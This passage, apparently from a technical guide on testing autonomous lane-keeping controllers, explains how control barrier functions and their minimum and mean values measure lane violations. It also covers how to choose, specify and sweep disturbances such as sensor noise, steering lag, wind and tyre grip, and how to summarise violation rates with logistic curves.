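The choice of formula can change which controller looks better on average. Suppose one controller holds the car 0.45 m off centre all the time, and another spends half its time at the centre and half at 0.8 m. The first has the higher mean under h₁ (0.61 against 0.49), but the second has the higher mean under h₂ (0.50 against 0.45). Comparing lowest values instead puts the first controller ahead under both formulas, as it would under any function that decreases as distance from the centre grows.

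### The condition that keeps h from becoming negative

A car that starts inside the safe set can leave it only if h passes through zero. Forbidding h to fall at all would prevent this, but the car could then never move away from the lane centre. The usual condition is looser:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. Near the centre h may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

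To see why this is enough, multiply h by exp(αt). The product changes at the rate (dh/dt + αh) · exp(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), and so

h(t) ≥ h(0) · exp(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 1 per second and a starting value of 0.72, h is at least 0.26 after one second and at least 0.09 after two.

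The condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. There −αh is positive, so h has to rise. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that a car pushed out of the safe set then heads back towards it. They prefer functions that are zero at the edge of the set to an older kind that grows to infinity there. The older kind has no usable value once the car has crossed the edge, when a tester needs one.

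### Looking one second ahead

On a straight road, the rate of change of h₁ is −2e · v · sin ψ, where v is the speed and ψ the heading error. The steering angle does not appear in this expression because steering changes the heading first and the position later. If the car is at the edge and pointing outwards, no steering angle can meet the condition at that moment. So h₁ marks the lane correctly, but a safety layer that controls only the steering cannot use it.

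Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, using a pendulum that a motor balances upright. If the safe set is an ellipse that limits tilt and speed, then at the largest permitted tilt and zero speed the motor's torque has no immediate effect on the barrier value, and the strict form of the condition fails. Subtracting a term proportional to tilt times speed fixes this by lowering the barrier value whenever the pendulum is moving away from upright.

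For the lane, the equivalent repair is to judge the car by where it will soon be. Let

p = e + τ · v · sin ψ

h = 0.81 − p²

with a look-ahead time τ of one second. Suppose the car is 0.3 m left of centre, travelling at 20 m/s and pointing 2° to the left. It moves sideways at 0.70 m/s, so p is 1.00 m and h is about −0.19, although the car still has 0.6 m of clearance.

This negative value forecasts a violation, but a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.4 m/s² would turn the car back before it reached the edge. Counting every negative h as a violation would greatly overstate the violation rate, so testers still need h₂ or the clearance itself to count violations.

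A car that starts in the lane stays in it as long as the look-ahead h is zero or above. The lateral error e always moves towards p, at the rate (p − e)/τ, so if p stays within 0.9 m, e does too.

Xiao and colleagues derive the same condition differently. Their lane-keeping layer has one barrier function for each edge, equal to a preset bound minus the lateral offset on the left and plus the offset on the right, and it applies the barrier condition twice. For the left edge of the invented lane, the first step requires de/dt ≤ α₁ · (0.9 − e), which is the same as p ≤ 0.9 with a look-ahead of 1/α₁. The network sets constants such as α₁ anew from each camera image, so in effect it keeps adjusting the look-ahead.

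### The smallest steering correction

With the look-ahead, the steering angle δ does appear. On a straight road

dp/dt = v · sin ψ + τ · (v²/L) · cos ψ · tan δ

where L is the wheelbase, 2.8 m in the earlier example. The barrier condition becomes −2p · dp/dt ≥ −αh, which sets a limit on δ.

A car 0.5 m left of centre and pointing 0.01 radians to the left drifts at 0.2 m/s, so p is 0.7 m and h is 0.32. With α = 1, the condition allows p to grow by at most 0.32/1.4 = 0.23 m/s. The drift accounts for 0.20 m/s of that, and each 0.001 radians of steering to the left adds 0.14 m/s, so the car may steer at most 0.0002 radians further left. If the network outputs 0.003 radians to the right, the safety layer leaves it unchanged. If it outputs 0.005 radians to the left, the layer reduces this to 0.0002, the nearest angle that meets the condition. In the earlier state with h at −0.19, the layer would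 require at least 0.0055 radians to the right, about a third of a degree.

When steering is the only control, the smallest correction amounts to clipping the network's proposal at a limit that depends on the car's state. Alan and colleagues write it as the minimum or maximum of the proposal and the limit, depending on whether increasing the control raises or lowers h.

The argument holds only if every state has a permitted steering angle that meets the condition. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a barrier function, so a function that would require more steering than the car has does not qualify. The safety layer also computes its correction only once per time step, so the condition can fail between steps. Either problem could explain why a test finds negative barrier values despite a safety layer.

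### Minimum and mean barrier value

Test reports usually reduce thousands of barrier values to a minimum and a mean. A crossing can be invisible in the mean. If a car spends 59 seconds of an episode at the lane centre and one second at a lateral error of 1 m, with its side over the edge, its mean h₁ is 0.79. That is higher than the mean of 0.72 for a car that stays 0.3 m off centre throughout and never comes near the edge.

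Published results also show that a controller with a high mean barrier value can be unsafe. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) tested eight controllers that steered a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Their barrier function was the squared distance to an obstacle's center minus its squared radius. The controller with the highest mean value, 48.7, had a minimum of −80.8, which is deep inside an obstacle. The two versions of their own design had lower means, 37.2 and 31.6, but neither entered an obstacle in 100 runs.

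The minimum does reveal a crossing, but it depends on the number of episodes. Adding an episode can lower the overall minimum but never raise it. Suppose the lowest h₂ in each episode of one controller follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The lowest value would then average about 0.17 over 10 episodes, 0.02 over 100 episodes and −0.09 over 1,000 episodes. A minimum from 20 episodes of one controller therefore can't be compared fairly with a minimum from 200 episodes of another.

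Recording the minimum barrier value, h, for each episode separately solves most of this problem. The median or 10th percentile of these minima does not drift downwards as the test grows, but it does become more precise. If h is zero exactly at the lane edge, the share of episodes with a negative minimum is the violation rate per episode.

The minimum barrier value measures how far the car went past the safety boundary, but not how long it stayed there. A car that reaches −0.05 for one time step gets the same minimum as one that stays at −0.05 for ten seconds.

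### A warning state as a band of h

A tester can define a warning state as a band of barrier values, 0 ≤ h < h_w. In the invented test, the warning state starts at a lateral error of 0.6 m, so h_w is 0.45 for h₁ and 0.30 for h₂. If the tester used 0.30 for h₁ too, the warning state would start at 0.71 m and cover 19 cm of lateral error instead of 30 cm.

With the look-ahead function, a single band can replace two thresholds. In the previous section, flagging the drifting car required a time threshold and flagging the parallel car a clearance threshold. Their look-ahead values are 0.17 and 0.32, so a band up to 0.45 flags both.

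The look-ahead value can be negative while the car is still inside the lane. The car at 0.3 m and 2°, for example, has a value of −0.19, so a band that starts at zero would exclude it, even though it needs correction more urgently than either of the others. For a look-ahead function, the warning state should therefore include every state inside the lane with h below h_w, even when h is negative.

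### How far h can fall under a disturbance

The barrier condition assumes that the car moves as the equations predict. A disturbance may therefore make h negative even with a perfect safety layer. Input-to-state safety means that h can fall below zero only by a limited amount, which grows with the size of the disturbance.

The simplest version takes one step. If the disturbance lowers dh/dt by at most w, the layer can only ensure

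dh/dt ≥ −αh − w

When h falls to −w/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further. A car that starts in the safe set therefore keeps h ≥ −w/α.

Xu and colleagues checked such a bound in a car-following simulation. The safety rule required a gap D of at least 1.8 seconds' travel, so the barrier function was h = D − 1.8v, where v is the following car's speed. An unknown road slope of up to 10% rose and fell with a 20-second period. This changed the car's acceleration by up to 0.981 m/s², which lowered dh/dt by up to 1.766 m/s. With α = 5, the bound is 1.766/5 = 0.3532 m. In the simulation, h fell to about −0.3525 m.

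The match is nearly perfect because the slope changes slowly. With α = 5, h settles within a fraction of a second, so it had time to reach almost the full drop before the slope changed. If h is treated as a simple lag, the predicted drop for a 20-second wave is 99.8% of the bound, which is exactly 0.3525 m. For a one-second wave, the same calculation gives only 62%. The bound covers the worst disturbance of a given size, so a test with a quickly changing disturbance may produce a drop far below it.

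Xu and colleagues also varied α from 1 to 10 and the slope from 10% to 40%. The drop grew with the slope and shrank with α, and it always stayed within the bound. However, the car braked harder as α rose.

The same reasoning gives figures for the invented lane. If the look-ahead function is written as 0.9 − |p|, in metres, and the steering system adds a constant error of 0.001 radians, the error lowers dh/dt by up to 0.14 m/s. The car may then end up as much as 14 cm over the lane edge with α = 1, or about 3 cm with α = 5. Doubling the error doubles both distances.

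Alan and colleagues change the layer itself to shrink the drop. They require

dh/dt ≥ −αh + G²/ε

in the absence of disturbance, where G measures how strongly the control moves h and ε is a constant that the designer picks. An error of size w in the control can lower dh/dt by at most |G| · w. Since G²/ε − |G| · w is never less than −εw²/4, the lowest possible value of h is −εw²/(4α), and a small ε makes this as close to zero as the designer likes. Their pendulum had a disturbance of 0.75 newton-metres, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.15, which gives a bound of about −0.1. In the simulation the ordinary layer let the pendulum leave its safe set, while the layer with the extra term kept h above zero throughout. So the bound was far from tight here, whereas in the car-following example it was almost exact.

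They then tested the method on a full-size truck following another vehicle. The truck's brakes did not respond as modeled, and with the ordinary layer the truck got closer than the safe distance. After they measured the mismatch and added the extra term, the truck kept a safe distance.

The bound also helps testers find errors. If the lowest h in a test falls below it, something in the set-up is wrong, such as the vehicle model, the assumed size of the disturbance or the safety layer's code. A learned controller without a safety layer has no such bound, so a test can only measure how far its barrier values fall.

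### PoSafeNet and conflicting barriers

A car often has to respect several barriers at once, and these can conflict. If a parked car blocks part of the lane, staying in the lane and avoiding a crash may require opposite steering. PoSafeNet, designed by Wong and colleagues, resolves such conflicts by priority. The designer ranks some safety rules above others but does not have to rank every pair. For driving, avoiding a collision ranks above staying within either lane edge, and the two edges are not ranked against each other.

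The network proposes steering and acceleration, and the layer then corrects the proposal for one rule at a time. Each rule has the form A · u ≥ c, where u is the pair of commands, and the smallest correction has an exact formula:

u′ = u + Aᵀ · max(0, c − A · u) / ‖A‖²

If the proposal already meets the rule, the maximum is zero and the proposal is unchanged. The highest-ranked rule is applied last, so no later correction can undo its effect. Several copies of the network's final stage each apply the rules in a different permitted order. The hard version of PoSafeNet selects one copy, and the mixture version takes a weighted average of the copies' outputs.

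Wong and colleagues tested the design in VISTA, the simulator that redraws real recordings, with 100 runs per controller. The car started up to 0.5 m off centre, with one parked car 20 to 30 m ahead and a second 30 to 40 m beyond the first. Each parked car stood 0.1 to 1.5 m to one side of the lane centre. A run ended at a fixed time or at a collision. The comparison included a plain network and three other networks with safety layers, including one with BarrierNet, the layer Xiao and colleagues used.

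| Controller | Runs without a crash | Lowest collision barrier | Lowest lane margin | Time out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 15% | −33.6 | −1.90 | 1.9% |
| BarrierNet with lane rule | 0% | −44.9 | 0.07 | 0% |
| BarrierNet without lane rule | 100% | −0.2 | −4.23 | 28.9% |
| ABNet with lane rule | 25% | −46.2 | −0.03 | 6.6% |
| ABNet without lane rule | 100% | 5.7 | −2.24 | 31.4% |
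| DFBNet with lane rule | 100% | 12.4 | −2.62 | 37.7% |
| DFBNet without lane rule | 100% | 13.1 | −2.78 | 37.9% |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 1.2 | −0.93 | 19.9% |
| PoSafeNet, hard | 100% | 2.7 | −0.63 | 36.7% |

Six controllers finished every run without a crash but spent 20 to 38% of the time outside the lane. BarrierNet with the lane rule never left the lane and crashed in every run. Its lane record is weak evidence of good lane keeping, because a car that drives straight into the first obstacle also stays in its lane until the run ends. Leaving the lane was sometimes right in this test, so the table gives little information about how these controllers would keep to an empty lane.

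BarrierNet without the lane rule had a slightly negative collision barrier value but did not crash, because the barrier function uses a circle larger than the obstacle, and the car entered the circle without hitting the obstacle. Violations can also differ in depth and duration. The hard version of PoSafeNet strayed less far from the lane at its worst moment than the other version did, but it spent almost twice as long outside the lane.

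The paper's mean lane margins are easy to misread. The paper defines its mean barrier values as averages over time and over runs. The lane margin is a fixed distance minus the lateral error, so a smaller average error should go with a larger average margin. But the mixture version has both the smaller average error (1.03 against 1.40) and the smaller average margin (−0.49 against −0.32), so the two columns can't be averages over the same time steps. Averaging the lowest margin of each run would explain the figures. A test report should therefore give the exact formulas for the minimum and mean barrier values as well as for h.

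In another experiment, Wong and colleagues kept the same barriers but reversed the priorities, putting the lane edges above collision avoidance. The car never left the lane, but it crashed in 59% of runs. With a fixed order that put collision avoidance first, it never crashed but spent 32% of the time out of the lane. All of these controllers had a correct barrier function for the lane edge, so knowing that a design includes one is little help in predicting how the car will drive when rules conflict. Wong and colleagues note that the driving task may not meet the conditions of their safety proof, and they treat the driving results as purely empirical.

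### When the barrier value itself is wrong

A safety layer computes h from the state it is given. Suppose a camera-based estimate places the car 10 cm nearer to the lane centre than it is. When the side of the car reaches the lane edge, h₁ is zero, but the layer computes 0.17 and does not intervene. The drive would look safe in a log of the layer's own values. Testers should therefore compute h from the simulator's true state and ideally log the layer's value next to it.

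In their 2022 BarrierNet experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that crashes in obstacle avoidance generally became more frequent as the error in the estimated state grew. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position had the largest effect, since a large error can put the estimated position on the wrong side of the car and make the layer steer towards the real obstacle. Some of the groups with large errors contained few runs, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. A few crashes occurred even with the true positions, and Xiao and colleagues attributed these to a mismatch in the vehicle model and to the gaps between the layer's time steps.

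The barrier function itself can also be wrong, especially if a network learned it. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) trained one network to follow a path and a second to act as its barrier function. They divided the boundary, where h is zero, into small cells and checked whether h was sure to rise in each one. An almost-barrier function passes this check on most of the boundary but not all of it, and the car might cross the boundary in the remaining cells.

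The check failed on 0.95% of the boundary for the kinematic bicycle model, 8.86% for TORCS (a racing simulator with more realistic tyres) and 13.6% for a third model in which the tyres could slip. These percentages are shares of the boundary, not chances of leaving the lane, so a failed share of 1% could matter more than one of 9% if the car visits the failed part more often. The check relied on sampled motion and neglected small higher-order terms, so even for the cells that passed, it falls somewhat short of a strict proof.

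The learned safe set also reflects the controller it came from. Qin and colleagues built it from states that their own network had visited, and then found that this network left the set less often than two conventional controllers did. That comparison favours the network by construction. Leaving the set means driving unlike the network, which may or may not be dangerous. (They also used the failed cells to warn a human driver in advance, a form of runtime monitoring.)

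### States that are safe on the map but already lost

The most common mistake is to base h on geometry alone. A car 5 cm inside the lane edge and moving outwards quickly has positive clearance, but steering may no longer be able to keep it in the lane. A state is recoverable if the car can still perform at least one manoeuvre that avoids the violation.

For the invented lane, a simple recoverable barrier is the clearance c minus the sideways stopping distance from the previous section, leaving out the response time:

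h_r = c − V²/(2a)

V is again the outward speed, and a is the available sideways deceleration, here 4 m/s². The three functions give quite different values, all in metres, for the same three states.

| State | Clearance barrier, 0.9 − \|e\| | One-second look-ahead, 0.9 − \|p\| | Recoverable barrier, h_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m off centre, pointing 2° outwards | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 m off centre, parallel to the lane | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
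| 0.85 m off centre, pointing 2° outwards | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.01 |

The clearance barrier gives the last two cars the same value, although only one of them can be saved. The look-ahead flags the car that can't be saved, but it also flags the first car, which has plenty of room. Only the recoverable barrier separates the cars correctly, and computing it requires the grip of the tyres.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured how often a geometric check wrongly classes a state as safe. They sampled 12,000 states of a small racing car near an obstacle and simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each, combining braking, steering and full-throttle swerves. A state counted as safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear of the obstacle for 1.5 seconds. Of the states that were safe by geometry, 2.6% failed this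 test. The share was 0.34% below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

The 2.6% figure depends on the sample, which covered states around an obstacle rather than ordinary driving, and on the list of manoeuvres. With only one manoeuvre, 6.5% of the states looked lost, and the share levelled off at about 2.6% once the list had eighteen. The rise with speed is the more general result, so there is more reason to use a recoverable barrier in a lane test at motorway speed than in a car park.

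A safety layer with the wrong vehicle model can be worse than none. Vamsi and colleagues raced the same simulated car on 200 new track layouts at each of two speeds. At 4 m/s, a planner without a safety layer hit something or left the track on 12 layouts. With a layer whose barrier assumed a kinematic model, which leaves out tyre slip and steering lag, that number rose to 70. At 3.5 m/s it rose from 1 to 58. With their own layer, which learned both the car's motion and the recoverable states from data, the car never hit anything or left the track at either speed. But it stalled more often, on 31 layouts instead of 20 at 4 m/s, so counting only crashes would miss part of the layer's effect.

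Their learned barrier was not exact either. Requiring only h ≥ 0 would have accepted 1.7% of the unsafe states held out for checking. Requiring h ≥ 0.1 lowered this to 0.076%, and h ≥ 0.2 accepted none, so they used 0.2. Small positive values of a learned barrier therefore deserve little trust, and a tester can use the same kind of check to decide where the warning band should begin. The margin is reliable only under the conditions used to choose it. At 6 m/s the front tyres reached the limit of their grip, and the layer steered the car into the wall.

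## Choosing the disturbances and their levels

The invented test runs at disturbance levels from 0 to 2, with no unit. To repeat it, another tester would need to know what the disturbance acts on, how large it is in physical units and how it changes over time, which can matter as much as its size.

### Kinds of disturbance

| Disturbance | Physical cause | Usual units | Failure it tends to expose |
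|---|---|---|---|
| Image or sensor noise | Faulty pixels, electrical interference | Share of pixels; metres or degrees | Jerky steering |
| Lost lane markings | Worn paint, glare | Share of time and length of each gap | Drift without usable input |
| Bias in estimated position or heading | Misaligned camera, map error | Metres, degrees | Steady offset towards one edge |
| Steering error | Misaligned wheels, imprecise steering motor | Radians | Steady offset or slow wandering |
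| Steering delay or lag | Computing time, slow steering motor | Seconds | Weaving that grows |
| Side wind and road bank | Gusts, sloping road | Newtons and newton-metres; m/s and degrees | Drift to one side |
| Tyre grip | Water, snow | Friction coefficient | Sliding wide in bends |
| Road curvature | Bends | 1/metres | Running wide or cutting the bend |
| Scene or weather | Snow, motion blur, unfamiliar roads | Named conditions or severity grades | Misreading where the lane is |

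Noise in single pixels is a poor substitute for bad weather. *S-RAF* (2024) models camera faults by turning random pixels black or white, independently of their neighbours. Snow or motion blur changes whole regions of the image, so a network may handle one kind of disturbance and fail on the other. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests snow, blur and errors in the car's estimated position and heading. It adds the position and heading errors only to the network's inputs and keeps the scoring data clean, which a lane test also needs to do.

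Real sensor errors also persist over time. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) notes that simple Gaussian noise does not capture the errors of real perception systems. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes models that predict each sensor error from the previous one.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets both the share of time that other vehicles go undetected and the average length of the gaps in detection, up to 10 seconds. The same two settings also work for lost lane markings. If the markings are missing for 10% of a 60-second episode, the gaps could be 60 separate time steps of 0.1 seconds or a single stretch of six seconds. A car at 20 m/s that holds a heading error of 0.01 radians drifts 2 cm sideways in one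 step but 1.2 m in six seconds.

### Why independent noise averages out

The bicycle model shows why a constant steering error moves the car so much further than independent errors of the same size, as in the earlier comparison of prediction errors. At 20 m/s, with a 2.8 m wheelbase and steps of 0.1 seconds, a steering error d changes the heading by 0.714 · d. Each later step then moves the car sideways by 2 m times that change. If nothing corrects the car, its lateral error after n steps is

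e(n) = 1.43 · Σ (n − 1 − j) · d(j)

where d(j) is the steering error at step j, and j runs from 0 to n − 1. If all the errors equal d, the sum is about 0.71 · n² · d. If they are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of d, many cancel and the typical result is only about 0.82 · n^1.5 · d. The constant error therefore moves the car about √(3n)/2 times as far, and this ratio keeps growing. Errors that last for a while before changing, like slow gusts, fall in between. The table adds two such cases to the earlier figures for errors of 0.001 radians over 3.6 seconds.

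| How the steering error changes | Typical sideways movement |
|---|---|
| New random value every 0.1 s | 0.17 m |
| New random value every 0.6 s | 0.43 m |
| New random value every 1.2 s | 0.60 m |
| Constant | 0.90 m |

Independent noise also has less effect when the simulator runs in finer steps. Drawing a new value every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1 reduces the typical movement from 0.17 m to 0.06 m. A tester should therefore set the interval between noise values in seconds, separately from the simulator's time step.

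A controller reduces the drift, but a constant steering error still moves the car further than independent errors of the same size. *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Vörös and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple baseline controller that steers by −0.007 · e − 0.27 · ψ, where e is the offset from the lane centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. In the example car, a constant steering error of 0.001 radians would hold this controller 14 cm off centre, where its correction cancels the error. Independent errors of the same size would scatter the car around the centre with a standard deviation of 2.4 cm. An error that swings between 0.001 radians left and right every 20 seconds would push the car out by 13 cm. Some controllers estimate a constant error and remove it, but they still need time to follow a changing one.

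### What "10% noise" leaves out

A noise level given as a percentage needs a stated distribution. Noise spread evenly between −10% and +10% never exceeds 10% in either direction, while normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10% does so about a third of the time.

A noise level given as a percentage also has to be a percentage of a suitable quantity. In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, Lee multiplies the measured lateral offset and heading by random factors close to one. At a noise level of 2%, the position error is at most 1 cm when the car is 0.5 m off centre and zero when it is exactly at the centre, so this noise cannot represent a camera that misplaces the lane by 10 cm.

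*CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated 1:43-scale race cars, adds noise to each of the car's map coordinates in proportion to its value. A car 1 m from the map's origin along one axis therefore gets ten times as much noise in that coordinate as a car 10 cm from it. Moving the origin would change the test without changing the road or the car. Specifying the noise in metres avoids this.

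Two disturbances with the same nominal level can differ in strength. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the steering rate with either independent noise or slowly varying noise, in which each fluctuation fades over about half a second, and uses σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for both. In the independent version, σ is the standard deviation in radians per second. In the slowly varying version, σ sets how strongly new randomness enters, and the standard deviation is only about half of σ. Yet at ten steps per second, the slowly varying noise adds up over a long drive to about 1.6 times the total of the independent noise. The two versions therefore differ in both momentary size and accumulated effect, so comparing them at equal σ does not isolate the effect of timing.

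### Side force and turning moment

A disturbance is easier to judge when it is given in physical units. *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence* (Moyalan, Narayanan and Vaidya, 2024) tested a non-learned lane-keeping controller on a simulated 1,589 kg car at 24 m/s. The tests applied a side force of up to 800 newtons in either direction, representing gusts and road bank, and a turning moment of up to 400 newton-metres, representing gusts and hydroplaning (tyres losing contact with a wet road). Both stayed constant during each of the ten runs, and the car returned to the lane centre in every run.

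For this car, 800 N equals the sideways pull of a road banked at about 2.9°. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tests lane changes on roads banked at up to 8°, which would pull the same car sideways with about 2,170 N.

Wind's turning moment can be more dangerous than its side force. The following estimates use Moyalan and colleagues' tyre values and assume that a side force at the car's centre of mass does not turn the car. Without any correction, the 800 N force moves the car sideways at about 0.06 m/s, so it takes 14 seconds to move 0.9 m. The 400 newton-metre moment turns the car by about 1.1° per second and moves it the same distance in about two seconds, roughly the effect of a constant steering error of 0.002 radians. Modelling wind only as a side force could therefore leave out most of the danger. The kinematic bicycle model cannot represent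 either disturbance directly, because its tyres never slip.

The controller passed all ten runs, each with a constant disturbance inside the stated limits. The runs did not include gusts that start suddenly or reverse, and because none of them failed, they also do not show how much more force the controller could take.

### Steering lag and delay

Chen and colleagues model a steering system that responds gradually:

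dδ/dt = (u − δ) / ξ

where u is the commanded steering, δ the actual steering and ξ the lag. (They write both as the tangent of the angle, which is nearly the same for small angles.) With a lag of 0.3 seconds, the wheels make 63% of a requested change within 0.3 seconds and 95% within 0.9 seconds.

One study simulated a 1.8 m wide car driving at 10 m/s in a 3.5 m lane. Its safety layer, designed for steering without lag, kept the car inside the safe set when the steering responded at once, but not when the steering lagged by 0.3 seconds. A revised layer applied the barrier function to a predicted state, which is the current state plus 0.3 seconds times its rate of change. The predicted state follows the same equations as a car without lag, so the original safety proof still applies. The revised layer kept the car in its lane.

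This proof requires the true lag, so a test should include lags both shorter and longer than the one in the design. It should also treat a pure delay separately, because with a delay the wheels do nothing at first and then follow the old command in full. With Chen and colleagues' baseline controller in the 20 m/s example car, swings begin to grow at a delay of about 0.66 seconds but only at a lag of about 1.9 seconds (treating time as continuous). Half a second of latency could therefore be close to the limit or far from it, depending on whether it is a delay or a lag.

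### Grip, curvature and impossible levels

At some disturbance levels, no controller can keep the car in its lane. To follow a bend of curvature κ at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v² · κ, and its tyres can supply at most the friction coefficient times gravity. At 20 m/s, the tightest bend a car can follow has a radius of about 51 m with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 136 m with a coefficient of 0.3. If the car leaves the lane in a tighter bend, it was going too fast, and the failure isn't evidence of a steering fault.

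The simulator may not reproduce this limit. In one of Lee's numerical simulations, a car takes a bend with a curvature of 0.08 per metre at 20 m/s and stays close to the lane centre. This requires a lateral acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times what a friction coefficient of 1 can supply. The simulated car can reach it because its tyre forces grow in proportion to slip, with no upper limit.

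### A procedure for choosing the levels

The first disturbance level should be zero, with the same roads and starting states as the others. A violation at that level reveals a weakness that the disturbance did not cause. The next level should differ from zero only in the factor under study. In CAPE, a single noise setting rises from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, but any value above zero also switches on a steering delay, drifting sensor bias, crosswind and errors in the car's assumed mass and grip. If performance drops between 0 and 0.5, we can't tell which of these changes caused it.

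At least one level should match a measured condition, so that readers can see how far the hardest test lies beyond normal operation. The teleoperation study draws its delays from a distribution based on 4G network measurements, with a typical value of about 60 milliseconds, and extends the test to 500 milliseconds. Levels also need units, because level numbers alone do not show how large a disturbance is. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tested a real car at seven noise levels, with one drive at each. Its highest level has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in the car's position and 0.1° in its heading, compared with 4 m and 10° at the highest level in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*.

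The range should then extend until the controller fails in most episodes, unless the levels reach a physical limit first. The invented test stops too soon. Four of ten episodes include a violation at level 2, the last level, so the breakdown point may be higher. A short pilot run at 2.5 and 3 would help find it. The tester can then add more levels where the violation rate rises, for example at 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, and run fewer episodes at 0.5. The main test should use new episodes, because the tester used the pilot results to choose the levels.

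Varying one factor at a time keeps the test small and shows which factor caused a failure. Six factors at five levels each, including a shared zero, need 25 settings, while testing every combination would need 15,625. But single-factor tests miss failures that need two causes, such as a gust and a slippery bend. After the single-factor tests, the tester can combine factors that plausibly occur together or worsen the same weakness, such as delay and low grip, which both slow the car's response to steering.

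### The same starts and random draws for every controller

A comparison is fairer when every controller faces the same starting states and the same random disturbances. Suppose controllers A and B each drive the same 100 episodes. Both commit a violation in 25 episodes, only A does in 15, and only B does in 5, so their violation rates are 40% and 30%. The standard error of the difference, which measures its typical chance variation, is 4.4 percentage points. With separate random draws for each controller, it would be 6.7 points, and reducing it to 4.4 would take about 240 episodes per controller.

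*BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) tests every drone controller in unknown wind on the same five batches of 500 episodes. Starting the random number generator from the same seed does not always give each controller the same disturbances. If one episode stops early or one controller uses random numbers of its own, all later draws shift. Giving each episode and each disturbance its own sequence of random numbers prevents this. The tester can also reuse a gust pattern at several strengths, but episodes that share a pattern are not independent evidence.

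A tester also has to decide whether a disturbance such as wind depends on time or on location, because this determines what counts as the same disturbance for different cars. Wind that depends on time suits a passing gust, and every car receives the same gust at the same moment. In BRACE, wind depends on location, so cars on different paths encounter different forces even though the wind is the same. This approach suits wind coming through a gap in a roadside barrier.

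### Tuning on the test levels

A controller chosen for its low violation count needs testing on new episodes, because luck plays a large part in small tests. If a developer tries 20 controller settings on ten episodes each, and every setting has a true violation rate of 20% per episode, there is a 90% chance that at least one finishes without a violation.

New random draws remove this kind of luck. Choi and colleagues, for example, chose controller settings and training checkpoints on separate validation episodes. But new draws do not protect against tuning to the type of disturbance. A controller tuned to a lag of exactly 0.3 seconds may do well in many new episodes with that lag and still fail at 0.4 seconds. The final test should therefore include some levels, and ideally one kind of disturbance, that were not used in development.

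### Grid, random sampling or worst-case search

| Method | Question it answers | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of fixed levels | How does the violation rate change as this disturbance grows? | The rate in everyday driving |
| Random sampling from an operating distribution | How often would violations occur in this mix of conditions? | Reliable evidence about rare extremes |
| Worst-case search | Can any disturbance within these limits cause a violation? | How likely that disturbance is |

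A grid is the natural choice for a disturbance sweep because it covers severe levels that random sampling would rarely produce. However, the violation rate averaged over the grid depends on how many severe levels the tester chose to include, so it is not useful as an overall rate.

Random sampling gives an overall rate, but only for the chosen distribution. Choi and colleagues tested one drone controller with wind forces drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.5 of the drone's weight, and again from 0.2 to 0.4. The average force was the same, but on one map the success rate was 66% with the wider range and 100% with the narrower one. For a lane test, the distribution should come from measured winds, road surfaces and sensor errors in the places where the car will drive.

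A worst-case search looks for the most harmful combination of disturbances within set limits, including their direction and timing. If it finds no violation, one may still exist unless the method covers every disturbance within those limits. Choi and colleagues derive a related threshold for wind, below which the vehicle can meet a chosen barrier condition in every safe state. In stronger wind, there is at least one state and wind direction in which no permitted command meets the condition. The threshold depends on the vehicle's limits and the barrier function, not on the controller, so it can help separate impossible tests from weak steering. Wind above the threshold doesn't necessarily cause a violation, because the barrier condition is stricter than staying safe at that moment.

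## Reading how safety changes as disturbance grows

A disturbance sweep gives one violation rate per disturbance level. In the invented test, the rates are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 40% at levels 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A plot of these results has the disturbance level on the horizontal axis, in physical units where possible, and the share of episodes with a violation on the vertical axis. Each point needs its count (4 of 10, not just 40%) and a confidence interval, because with ten episodes the rate can vary widely by chance.

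### Fitting a logistic curve

Testers often summarise such a plot with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (x − x₅₀)))

P(x) is the chance of a violation in an episode at level x. At x₅₀ the chance is one half, so x₅₀ is the breakdown point. β sets the steepness: the chance climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of 4.4/β. The fit picks the values of x₅₀ and β that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If a level had n episodes and k of them included a violation, the fit maximises

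Σ [ k · ln P(x) + (n − k) · ln(1 − P(x)) ]

where the sum runs over all levels.

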